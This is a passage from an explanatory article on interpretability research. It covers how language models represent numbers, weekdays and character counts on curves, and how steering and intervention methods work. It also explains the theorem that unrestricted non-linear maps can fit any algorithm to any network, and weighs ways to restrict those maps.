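| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix does better than the other approximations, including the polynomial, which has the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just any data. In the last three rows, the principal components do better than the helix, which suggests that the hidden vectors for numbers contain structure that the helix misses.

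Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by turning the circles, as on a clock. This requires products, as in

cos(x + y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y

These products are non-linear, but they belong to the model's mechanism. A rotation changes only the coordinates in which we describe the mechanism's inputs and outputs, however non-linear the mechanism is. The evidence includes a good fit between the helix for a + b and the hidden vector at the last token. This fit shows the format of the answer, but a different method of addition could produce the same format.

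### Counting characters

A language model that breaks lines in fixed-width text has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists of tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They averaged the hidden vectors of an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six directions captured 95% of the variance among them.

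The count is represented in more than one dimension, although a linear probe predicted it with an R² of 0.985, which could easily have led one to conclude that it lies along a line. The researchers explain the extra dimensions as a compromise between using one dimension per count, which would take 150 dimensions, and using a single line, which would make neighbouring counts too hard to distinguish.

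Deleting the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer did substantial harm only where the next token was a line break. They also took a prompt in which the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit within the limit of 50. Within the subspace, they subtracted the average vector for the actual character count and added the average for another count. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

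The last step of the computation also suits rotations. The model has to combine the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word, and Gurnee and colleagues report that it represents the two in nearly orthogonal subspaces. This lets a flat boundary separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Orthogonal subspaces are one of the conditions under which a rotation is guaranteed to separate variables.

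### Straight lines leave the curve

An interchange intervention jumps from one state to another, so the states between them don't matter. They do matter in steering, where researchers often add a small multiple of a vector and increase it gradually. On the ideal circle of weekdays, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), near the centre, where no day lies. Tuesday or Wednesday is the nearest day for two thirds of the arc from Monday to Thursday, but for only 29% of the straight line. The later layers were not trained on states like these, so there is little reason to expect sensible output.

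In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of path in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the hidden vectors for each answer, such as each day, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Manifold steering moves the hidden vector along this curve. They fitted another curve through the model's ordinary output distributions and added up the steered outputs' distance from it over the whole path.

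| Concept | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn, while steering along the straight line often made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. The researchers also searched for hidden vectors that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. For weekdays, the path they found was closer to the fitted curve of activations (R² of 0.77) than a straight line was (0.42). *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast for models that estimate a probability distribution, where straight-line steering led to predictions far from the intended distribution.

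But both paths begin and end at the same averages, so a test of only the endpoints would give them equal scores. The experiments give a reason to avoid straight lines when steering, but they don't show that a rotation fails to isolate the days.

Rotation is another linear way to move between values, besides adding a vector. If the days of the week lie on an ideal circle, rotating the plane by 51.4 degrees advances every day by one. On the helix, going from a to a + k adds k along the line and rotates each circle by its own angle. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, worked out when a change in the input has a linear counterpart in the hidden space. For a linear encoder, the condition is that inputs sharing a hidden vector still share one after the change. If an input has two parts, u and v, and the encoder keeps only u, a probe can read u perfectly. But if the change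 swaps u and v, no operation on the hidden vector can produce the result, because the encoder discarded v.

Sun tested the idea on colour in image models, using pictures whose hue went once round the colour circle. Between 84% and 88% of the variation lay in two circular components, one that turned once and one that turned twice, and their planes were nearly the same for different shapes. But a single family of linear maps did not work for the whole circle, although maps adapted to the starting hue did, so the representation departs from the ideal one. Sun also found much of the structure in an untrained network, which suggests that it comes partly from the images and the architecture.

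### Between the days

If the circle of weekdays represents a continuous variable, the points between two days should also have meanings. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where the phrase "very early on" shifted a day's hidden vector towards the previous day and "very late on" shifted it towards the next. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) looked for such meanings in Llama-3.1-8B and found little sign of them.

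Clock times moved a day's point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Words unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the point halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same size in a direction outside the plane changed it by between one and two hours. As prompts became less definite about which of two days was meant, the points didn't fill the gap between the days but moved towards the centre, mostly staying in line with one of the two.

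Gupta and colleagues also steered around the circle at layer 2, a much earlier layer than Wurgaft and colleagues used. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that smooth changes from steering near the output don't imply a continuous variable inside the model. They acknowledge that the model's scores for the names of the days account for part of this step-like pattern. They also acknowledge that weekdays may be a special case because there are only seven. For weekdays, at least, an alignment seems to need only a label for each of seven regions.

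Gupta and colleagues' results on ordinary text pose a more direct problem for rotations. In the weekday plane, points for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. When the researchers changed the day in a sentence but kept the preceding words, they found that the context mostly shifts all seven days together. Subtracting this shift reduced the spread to 0.23. The plane therefore contains information about both the context and the day, and swapping its coordinates would transfer both. A better choice of plane might separate them, since the researchers chose this one to show the circle clearly rather than to isolate the day in swaps.

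### Surfaces that two variables share

A curve that represents one variable can always go into a block of its own, if no other variable needs the same directions. A curved surface that represents two variables is harder. Suppose a hidden vector stores a row x and a column y as

(x, y, −x² − y²)

We want to take the row from the source and keep the column from the base. If the base is row 0, column 1 and the source is row 1, column 0, the third coordinate must fall by 1. If the base is row 1, column 2 and the source is row 2, column 1, it must fall by 3. The source minus the base is (1, −1, 0) in both cases, so no linear swap produces both results. The reversible map that adds x² + y² to the third coordinate makes the swap possible, because the row and the column then have one coordinate each and the third is always zero.

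Wurgaft and colleagues found a surface that might behave like this. They gave a language model long sequences of words. Each word had a place on a hidden 5 × 5 grid, and each step in the sequence moved to a neighbouring place. The model's hidden vectors came to form a curved sheet, roughly half a sphere. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted sheet changed the predicted row and largely preserved the predicted column, and moving along the other did the reverse. Straight-line steering again made the predictions jump.

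This comes closer to showing a need for non-linear coordinates than any single curve does, but the comparison was with straight lines between points, not with a trained rotation. If later layers ignore the bend, as they might ignore the third coordinate in the example, a rotation that separates x from y would control the predictions just as well. Running DAS with separate subspaces for rows and columns would help settle whether non-linear coordinates are needed.

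### Learned non-linear interventions

Manifold steering requires researchers to know the shape of a concept in advance. Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, learns the coordinates instead. The method replaces the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network f, so that a swap becomes

h′ = f⁻¹(P·f(h_s) + (I − P)·f(h_b))

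As before, h_b and h_s are the base and source vectors, and P keeps the coordinates to swap. If f is a rotation, this is the DAS formula. Training adjusts f until the swaps have the desired effect. For a behaviour that doesn't correspond to a particular output word, Kim trains f so that the swap moves activations later in the network towards values typical of that behaviour.

Kim demonstrated the method on a behaviour that chat models learn in safety training, swapping one coordinate at one position. On a scale from 0 to 1, the intervention scored 0.81 in one model and 0.76 in another. When Kim restricted f to a linear map and kept the training the same, the scores were 0.01 and 0.07. The method worked best in the middle layers, which Kim takes as a sign that it can't create a feature wherever researchers look for one. Kim concludes that the behaviour depends on a non-linear feature.

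The comparison is too narrow to support that conclusion. The linear map could swap only one coordinate, and Kim didn't report results for a larger subspace. A single coordinate also fails on the circle of weekdays, which a two-dimensional rotation handles. Established methods that add or remove one direction at many positions scored about as well as the non-linear intervention, so linear interventions can also change the behaviour.

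Kim also argues that the non-linear edits are more precise, because their total size was more than a hundred times smaller than with those methods. But most of that difference comes from the number of positions edited. In one model, the non-linear edit had a length of 3.5 at one position, while adding a fixed direction produced a total of 1,816 over 572 positions, or about 3.2 at each. And because f can compute a different edit for every hidden vector, a small edit that changes the output need not correspond to any variable the model normally uses.

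### The state of the evidence in pretrained language models

In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that nobody knew of a causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model. The onion codes don't contradict this because they come from small recurrent networks trained on one task. The Othello network was trained only on game records, and it has a linear code for a more suitable variable. The circles, the helix and the counting curve come from pretrained language models, but they lie in linear subspaces, and Geiger and colleagues count such codes as linear.

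Three candidates remain: the non-linear extension of DAS that a team entered in the MIB benchmark competition, the curved sheet of Wurgaft and colleagues, and the feature that Kim reports. Kim claims most explicitly to have found a non-linear feature, but none of the three both rules out a rotation with a large enough subspace and shows that the model normally uses the non-linear variable. So as of October 2026, the statement by Geiger and colleagues still seems to hold for well-established examples, though it is now disputed.

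## Why unrestricted non-linear maps can fit any network to any algorithm

A reversible neural network like Kim's can represent a far wider range of maps than a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel prove that if every bijection is allowed as a translation, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. Researchers therefore can't determine which algorithm a network runs by checking whether such a translation exists.

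This problem has an older version in philosophy. If an object implements a computation whenever some mapping exists from its physical states to the computation's states, then almost any object implements almost any program. A common reply was that the object must also respond to interventions as the program does. Geiger and colleagues define implementation in these causal terms, but acknowledge that the reply fails if translations are unconstrained.

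### The theorem and its assumptions

The translation must treat each layer separately and leave inputs and outputs alone, but otherwise it can be any bijection, however irregular. The interventions are the swaps that researchers use in practice, including nested ones, which take a value from a run that already contains a swap. (They don't include setting a coordinate to a value that no run produces.) The theorem rests on five assumptions:

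1. One can number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, possibly without end. This holds for text and for digital images.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different hidden vectors (input-injectivity).
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden vector that leads to it without a tie (strict output-surjectivity). No real input needs to produce that hidden vector.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm. It has a neuron for each variable, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
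5. The network solves the task.

The fifth assumption covers runs without a swap. No map can change the network's output on these runs, because translating a hidden vector and then translating it back returns the same vector. None of the assumptions concerns how the network arrives at its answers.

### A network with four inputs

A simple example is a network that receives two bits and returns the first. Its hidden vector is (x₁, x₂), and it outputs 1 if the first coordinate exceeds 0.5, so the second bit has no effect on the output. The algorithm instead computes V = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and then outputs V ⊕ x₂, which equals x₁. Few people would say that the network runs this algorithm, even though their outputs always match.

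Linear maps lead to the same conclusion. Swapping V from (0, 1) into (0, 0) should raise the output, and swapping it from (1, 1) into (1, 0) should lower it. The source minus the base is (0, 1) both times, so no linear swap can do both, just as in the circuit with the variables D₁ and D₂.

The exclusive-or map of Zaghw and colleagues would be enough for this algorithm, but the following recipe works for any algorithm. The first step is to number the inputs and use each input's number for both new coordinates.

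| Input and hidden vector | New coordinates | V | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (2, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (3, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | 0 | 1 |

The alignment assigns the first new coordinate to V and leaves the second unassigned. The first coordinate identifies the input, so it determines V, which is 1 for the numbers 2 and 3 and 0 for 1 and 4. The second coordinate also identifies the input, so it still identifies the base input after a swap overwrites the first.

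Next, we assign hidden vectors to the swapped states. Swapping V from source 2 into base 1 gives the pair (2, 1). No input produces this pair, so we can choose its hidden vector. The algorithm's output for this swap is 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, so any unused hidden vector whose first coordinate exceeds 0.5 will work, such as (1, 21). The table shows one choice of hidden vectors for all 16 combinations.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 |
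|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 21) | (1, 31) | (0, 41) |
| Base 2 | (1, 12) | (0, 1) | (0, 32) | (1, 42) |
| Base 3 | (0, 13) | (1, 23) | (1, 0) | (0, 43) |
| Base 4 | (1, 14) | (0, 24) | (0, 34) | (1, 1) |

The first number in each hidden vector is the output that the algorithm requires. Off the diagonal, the second number only keeps the vectors distinct. On the diagonal, base and source are the same, so we get the original hidden vector back. To complete the map as a bijection, we send the pairs that aren't among these hidden vectors to the hidden vectors that aren't among the pairs, and leave every other point of the plane where it is.

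The network now passes all 16 swaps, so its IIA is 1.00. But to fill in the table, we had to work out the algorithm's answer for every combination of base and source. The map stores these answers, and the network only reads them off the first coordinate.

### From four inputs to infinitely many

The general proof repeats these steps at every layer that holds a variable of the algorithm. Each new coordinate identifies the hidden vector on its own, which is possible because the hidden vectors can be numbered, while there are uncountably many real numbers to use as labels. The spare coordinate carries forward the values of variables from earlier layers, including any that earlier swaps changed. Each combination of labels that arises only from a swap then goes to an unused hidden vector that leads to the required output.

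There is always an unused hidden vector that leads to the required output. By the third assumption, at least one hidden vector leads to that output without a tie. Because the network is continuous, every vector in a small enough ball around this one gives the same output. The ball contains uncountably many vectors, and ordinary runs and swaps use only countably many of them.

The amount of information in the map grows quickly. With 1,000 inputs, there are 999,000 swaps between different inputs for one variable, and up to a billion combinations for two variables that each have their own source.

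### How realistic the assumptions are

Although ReLU turns every negative number into zero, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights is input-injective at every layer with probability one, meaning that different inputs produce different hidden vectors. Their proof covers the hidden vectors of all tokens together, and they conjecture that the same holds for a single token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that transformer language models are injective when training begins and remain so during training. They also ran billions of tests on six language models without finding two inputs that share a representation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains that the main result of Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues concerns the final hidden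 vector at the last token, and cautions that real models store numbers with finite precision.

Output-surjectivity can fail in language models. Suppose the last hidden vector is a single number h, and three words have the vectors −1, 0 and 1. Their scores are −h, 0 and h, so the middle word ties with the others at h = 0 and scores below one of them at every other h. Language models have many more words than coordinates, so some words might never get the highest score. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely happens in practice.

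Finite precision also means that there are only finitely many labels and hidden vectors, rather than uncountably many. A 16-bit coordinate has at most 65,536 values, too few to give each of a million inputs its own label, but a variable can have two coordinates, which together have over four billion combinations of values. A million inputs form about 10¹² pairs of a base and a source, while a hidden vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers has up to 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ states. Finite precision therefore undermines the proof's method more than its conclusion, provided that enough of those states lead to each output.

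The map in the proof can be discontinuous, giving unrelated labels to neighbouring hidden vectors. Requiring the map to be continuous does not rule out a perfect alignment when there are finitely many possible inputs, as there are for a language model with a limited context. In two or more dimensions, a smooth reversible map can move any finite set of points to any other set of the same size, because it can carry each point around the others.

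Continuity matters more when the inputs fill a region, as the real-valued objects in hierarchical equality do. (Strictly speaking, such inputs also violate the first assumption.) A continuous coordinate can't have a different value at every point of a region with two or more dimensions, so this construction fails, though another might still work.

### Invertible networks as translations

Training may not find a map even if one provably exists, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues compared three kinds of map. With the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are, a search adds neurons one by one to each variable's group. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network, or RevNet.

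Each layer of a RevNet splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = a + F(b) and b′ = b + G(a′)

where F and G are ordinary small networks. To reverse the layer, one computes

b = b′ − G(a′) and a = a′ − F(b)

F and G don't have to be reversible themselves. For example, if F squares its input and G triples it, the pair (1, 2) becomes (5, 17). Subtracting 3 × 5 from 17 recovers the 2, and subtracting 2² from 5 recovers the 1. Making F and G larger, or stacking more layers, makes the translation more flexible but keeps it bijective, so it has none of the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder.

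The first experiments used networks with three layers of 16 neurons, which solved the hierarchical equality task with over 99% accuracy. The researchers trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones. The identity map generally did worst. With rotations, the IIA for the two equality variables fell sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With a ten-layer RevNet, it was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the RevNet results show no sign that the network merges the two comparisons in its later layers.

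The researchers then applied the maps to the first layer at different stages of training. The most complex RevNets reached an IIA above 0.80 even when the network had random weights. As training progressed, simpler maps also scored higher.

The theorem doesn't cover the random networks, because they can't do the task. They can still get a high IIA because most swaps combine different inputs and create states that no input produces. The map can place those states wherever the network gives the right output. The network's own answers constrain the map only when a swap reproduces a state that some input produces, so a network with low accuracy can get a high IIA if the test set has few such swaps.

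### Networks built to run a known algorithm

For a second task in the paper's appendix, the researchers trained networks to run a particular algorithm. This makes it harder to argue that the networks really do run every algorithm the flexible maps find, as a defender of those maps could argue about an ordinary network.

The input is three pairs of objects. The answer is True if the middle pair matches and at least one of the other pairs matches. One algorithm, And-Or-And, checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and combines the two results with "or". The other, And-Or, checks whether the middle pair matches, checks whether either outer pair matches, and combines the two results with "and". The two algorithms always give the same answer, by the distributive law of logic.

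The researchers trained one network so that groups of neurons in its second layer behaved like the variables of And-Or-And under swaps. With rotations, And-Or-And scored a perfect IIA in that layer, while And-Or scored only about 0.75. They trained another network to run And-Or, and there And-Or scored perfectly and And-Or-And about 0.65. With RevNets, the difference almost vanished for the first network, and both algorithms scored perfectly on the second.

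The variables of And-Or don't determine those of And-Or-And. If the middle pair and at least one outer pair match, we still don't know which outer pair it is. To score perfectly on And-Or-And, the RevNet must use other information about the input that remains in the hidden vector. So the RevNet fits And-Or-And as easily as it fits And-Or, the algorithm that the researchers trained into the network.

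### Language models that cannot do the task

The same thing happens in language models, for example on indirect object identification, the task on which Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2. In one example, a text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. The example is ABBA, so swapping in the variable's value from an ABAB text should change the answer to "Kristi".

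Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters by swapping half of the translated coordinates in the middle layer. Only the two larger models learn the task. Yet with RevNets, the IIA was perfect at all four sizes when the weights were random. After full training, it was lower in the two smaller models, though the algorithm could still be partly aligned with them. The researchers suspect that the smaller models' hidden vectors bunch together in a few directions late in training, which makes their information harder to extract.

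They also followed the largest model through its training. It starts to do the task at around step 3,000.

| Map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer RevNet | Nearly perfect throughout, even with random weights |
| Four-layer RevNet | Similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| One- and two-layer RevNets | Eventually perfect |
| Rotation | Follows the model's accuracy and is nearly perfect only at the end |

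An eight-layer RevNet's score hardly changes as the model trains, so it doesn't show when the model learned the task. The complexity of the map needed for a perfect score is more informative, because it falls as the model learns. The dip at step 1,000 may have a similar cause to the small models' low scores. The authors suggest that the model mostly predicts common words then and largely ignores the context, so its hidden vectors may be less useful to the map.

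### Finding the map

In the hierarchical equality task, even the RevNets failed to fit one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed near 0.50 with all three kinds of map. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists if its assumptions hold, so the researchers checked whether the network had lost the information. No two of the 1.28 million inputs had the same hidden vector in any of ten repetitions with different random seeds.

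The third layer still contained information about the first object's identity, but only in tiny differences between hidden vectors. The closest vectors with the same values for both equality variables were about 0.0003 apart. The closest vectors that differed in at least one of these values were about 0.015 apart, some 45 times farther. A map has to magnify the smaller differences to recover the first object's identity.

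The RevNet couldn't do this on the full training set, where its IIA never exceeded 0.55, even for the swaps it was trained on. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, it reached over 0.99. These results are consistent with a map that can memorise a small set of swaps but not a large one, and the authors conclude that the RevNet probably lacks the capacity for the function their proof describes. Geiger and colleagues also point out that reversible networks can fail to learn interventions that the theorem guarantees exist.

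The authors describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, because it requires perfect information about the network and its hidden states. Memorising the training data would not give a learned map good scores on held-out inputs, and most of the scores above come from held-out data, including those over 0.80 for random networks on hierarchical equality. The objects in that task are random vectors, so the RevNet must have learned something general about equality, and it probably computes part of the answer itself.

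The perfect score on the random 410-million-parameter language model depended on familiar names. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new, but the names in them also appeared in training. In a harder test with separate sets of names for training and testing, the researchers could no longer align the random model, even with complex maps. On the fully trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly and the rotation did reasonably well. In the discussion, the researchers report only that the learned map fails on new names, which is too broad because this happened only with random weights.

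Training a RevNet is also less reliable than one might expect from the theorem. For the smallest random model, the loss stayed level for about 2,000 steps and then suddenly dropped. For the two small models, training converged only with 64-bit numbers and a higher learning rate. The researchers also tested five more copies of the largest model, trained from different random seeds. They failed to align one that had learned the task, which they attribute to the training of the map. A low IIA with a flexible map is therefore weak evidence that no suitable map exists.

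### The dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only rotations will miss variables that are encoded non-linearly, such as the tokens in an onion representation, but if they allow any bijection, they will find the variables of every algorithm, even in networks that can't do the task. RevNets of different sizes allow maps between these extremes, but the definition of causal abstraction provides no basis for choosing a size.

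Researchers who train probes have faced the same choice. A simple probe may miss information that a network uses, while a complex one may learn the task itself. Flexible maps create a similar problem for causal methods, even though these methods test what happens when one changes the hidden vector. A flexible map can learn the right changes as easily as a flexible probe can learn the right labels. Researchers never agreed on a rule for choosing how complex a probe should be.

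The experiments seem to favour rotations, whose scores follow the language model's accuracy more closely than those of RevNets. The authors share the intuition that rotations are preferable but say that they can't justify it formally. The scores of rotations also sometimes exceed the model's accuracy, so rotations may learn part of the task too. Using such results as evidence for the LRH risks circularity, because the choice of rotations already assumes it. The authors recommend linear maps to researchers who have other reasons to think that the features they seek are linear. Other researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity.

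### Linear maps can mislead as well

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can pass intervention tests for the wrong reasons, by combining two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output.

Suppose a language model's hidden vector has a coordinate g, which is 1 for a feminine subject and −1 for a masculine one, and a coordinate n, which makes the verb plural when it is positive. Every subject is singular, so n is always −2. We can replace these coordinates with g and n − 2g, which is a reversible linear change. For a masculine base, n − 2g is 0. If we swap in g = 1 from a feminine source and keep n − 2g at 0, n becomes 2 and the verb turns plural. The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender determined the verb's number, although the model never uses gender to set the number.

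A rotation is less prone to this because it reads and writes along the same axis. In the example, it can raise n by at most half the difference in g, which takes n from −2 to −1, so the verb stays singular. But if the difference in g were larger or n were closer to zero, a rotation could succeed too. Sutter and colleagues prove that both kinds of map can produce these parasite features, though the conditions are stricter for rotations.

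Their experiments used maps with only slightly more freedom than a rotation. After rotating the hidden vector, they applied an invertible linear map to two of the coordinates and swapped one of the two resulting coordinates. In Pythia-1b, this was enough to make a subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama-3.1 8B, it produced a working "carry" variable for two-digit addition, which DAS had failed to find in the MIB benchmark.

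Sutter and colleagues argue that the carry variable is another parasite rather than a discovery. In the two-dimensional subspace, one direction separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction raises or lowers the answer by 10. The corresponding directions were not perpendicular for a genuine feature, the agreement of verbs with singular and plural subjects. The same method could also link the carry to changes of amounts other than 10. When the researchers deleted the subspace, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests, though not conclusively, that the model hardly needs the subspace to add, since language models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

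## Ways to restrict the map

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 gave the best-known versions of the philosophical argument that almost any object implements almost any computation. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock's atoms never stop moving, so over four seconds the rock passes through four different states, r₁ to r₄. If we count r₁ and r₃ as A, and r₂ and r₄ as B, the rock has run the program.

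David Chalmers replied that a program also determines what would have happened from a different starting state, whereas this mapping covers only the one history that occurred. He also described programs as automata whose states are lists of components. To implement such an automaton, an object needs a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the components do.

Geiger and colleagues make this reply precise in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The components become the variables of a causal model, the parts become groups of network coordinates, and constructive abstraction defines what it means for the groups to affect one another in the same way as the variables do. But they also allow a translation before the grouping, and if that translation can be any bijection, a "part" can be almost any function of the whole hidden vector.

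### Implementation and explanation

Geiger and colleagues also reply to the triviality theorem. They say that a network implements an algorithm, relative to a class of translations, if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation in the class. They could avoid triviality by narrowing the class, for example by admitting only "natural" parts or by requiring an independent account of what the parts represent. They decline to do so for the basic definition because, on their view, we learn from a causal explanation what to change to get a given effect. We can learn this from any perfect translation, however contrived, and use it to set one variable without disturbing the others. So they accept that nearly every network implements every algorithm for its task.

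They deny that every such implementation is a good explanation. We usually see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict what it will do with new inputs or after further training. Their example is a child who solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing the objects in each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed with arrows after learning to tell up from down. A translation that only fits the old examples doesn't support this kind of prediction.

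This is a reasonable account of what we want from an explanation, but a researcher can't use it to choose a translation. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks. They may also concede too much when they say that arbitrary translations give perfect control. The lookup table for the four-input network, for example, gives us control only over swaps we have already solved by hand.

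### Linear maps only

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps, which excludes the lookup table. Geiger and colleagues partly justify this restriction by arguing that later parts of the system can probably read linearly decodable information easily. Neuroscientists use linear maps between brains and models for similar reasons, though some consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others too restrictive.

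Restricting the map to be linear worked in the most informative test so far. On networks trained to run either And-Or-And or And-Or, rotations distinguished the algorithm the network was trained to run from the other one, while RevNets barely did. But the restriction wrongly excludes the tokens of an onion code, and it still admits parasite features.

Sutter and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a linear map to create a parasite. Suppose two groups of inputs lie about 2 apart along the direction that separates them, and each group is only 0.2 wide. Along the direction that steers the output, all hidden vectors lie between −2 and −1.5, and the output changes once the value exceeds 1. A swap between groups must add more than 3 to carry every vector past 1, so the map has to multiply the difference of 2 by slightly more than 1.5. A swap within a group then adds only about 0.3, which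 leaves the output unchanged, so parasites are easy to create when the groups are tight and well separated.

Sutter and colleagues expect such groups to be common because hidden vectors tend to cluster by feature. In one of their tasks, a linear map made a review's sentiment appear to depend on whether its subject was food or entertainment. A rotation would fail in the numerical example because it can add at most half of the difference. This is a reason to prefer rotations to general linear maps, even where the architecture doesn't favor them.

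### A price on complexity

One could allow non-linear maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers tried this earlier with probes, such as those that predict a word's part of speech, to keep the probes from learning the task themselves.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. In a control task, every word gets a random label that it keeps in all sentences. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them, so its score on them measures its capacity to memorise. Suppose a large probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while a small one scores 95% and 70%. Hewitt and Liang would prefer the small probe, because the gap between its scores is larger.

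Tiago Pimentel and others objected in 2020 with an argument from information theory. A network computes its hidden vectors from the sentence, so the vectors cannot contain more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much, even if the weights are random. To measure that information, one should use the most powerful probe available. A preference for simple probes must therefore rest on a different question, such as how easily the network could use the information.

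The triviality theorem relies on the same assumption about different inputs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* lists further proposals from the probing debate, including plotting accuracy against complexity and measuring description length. It also notes that researchers have already applied control tasks to causal interventions.

Description length makes the trade-off explicit by adding the bits needed to specify the map to the bits needed to correct its errors. This criterion rejects a lookup table for a true/false task, because the table needs about one bit per swap, no fewer than a plain list of the answers. The choice between a rotation and a learned non-linear map is less clear, because it depends on how many swaps the researcher chooses to count. Suppose the rotation has an IIA of 0.90 and the non-linear map has an IIA of 0.99. Correcting the errors then takes about 0.47 bits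 per swap for the rotation and 0.08 for the non-linear map. Over 10,000 swaps, the non-linear map saves about 3,900 bits, so it can have about 240 more 16-bit parameters than the rotation before its total description is longer. Over 10 million swaps, it can have about 240,000 more.

It is also unclear which kind of complexity to penalise. A reversible change within one variable's block is harmless, however complex it is, but a penalty on the size of the whole map would count it as heavily as mixing blocks to compute the answer.

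The complexity of the algorithm matters too. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that fits the tree algorithm except for one pair of objects that it wrongly treats as equal. We could write the mistake into the algorithm and get a perfect fit. But if we keep the simpler algorithm, we can explain the wrong answer by saying that the network misrepresents this pair. So the algorithm with the highest IIA may not be the best explanation.

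### New inputs and untrained networks

Testing on held-out data excludes a lookup table, which has no entries for new inputs. But held-out data of the same kind as the training data don't exclude every misleading map. RevNets scored well on random hierarchical equality networks even with new objects, and the parasite in which gender controls verb number also worked on held-out sentences.

Changing the kind of input is a harder test. When the inputs contained new names, a RevNet could still align a trained language model but not a random one. Geiger and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which linear translations helped predict whether a language model would succeed on variants of a task, such as when prices were in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. These predictions are about the model's ordinary behaviour, so a map can't succeed merely by producing the right output after a swap.

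But this test can wrongly exclude real variables. A network may compute a variable one way for familiar names and another way for rare ones, or compute it only in a narrow range of contexts. A map that fails on new inputs may still be correct for the old ones.

Another check is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights and compare the scores. The eight-layer RevNet did about equally well on the trained and random networks, so its score is not evidence for or against the trained network computing the variable. A map powerful enough to compute a variable itself will score well whether or not the network computes it.

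Comparing the trained network with a random one can also miss parasites. A parasite depends on a direction that consistently steers the output, and training may create that direction. The map would then fail on the random network and succeed on the trained one, as it would for a genuine variable. A more demanding comparison uses another trained network that is known to run a different algorithm, as in the And-Or experiments, but researchers can do this only when they can train the networks themselves.

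### Staying within the normal range

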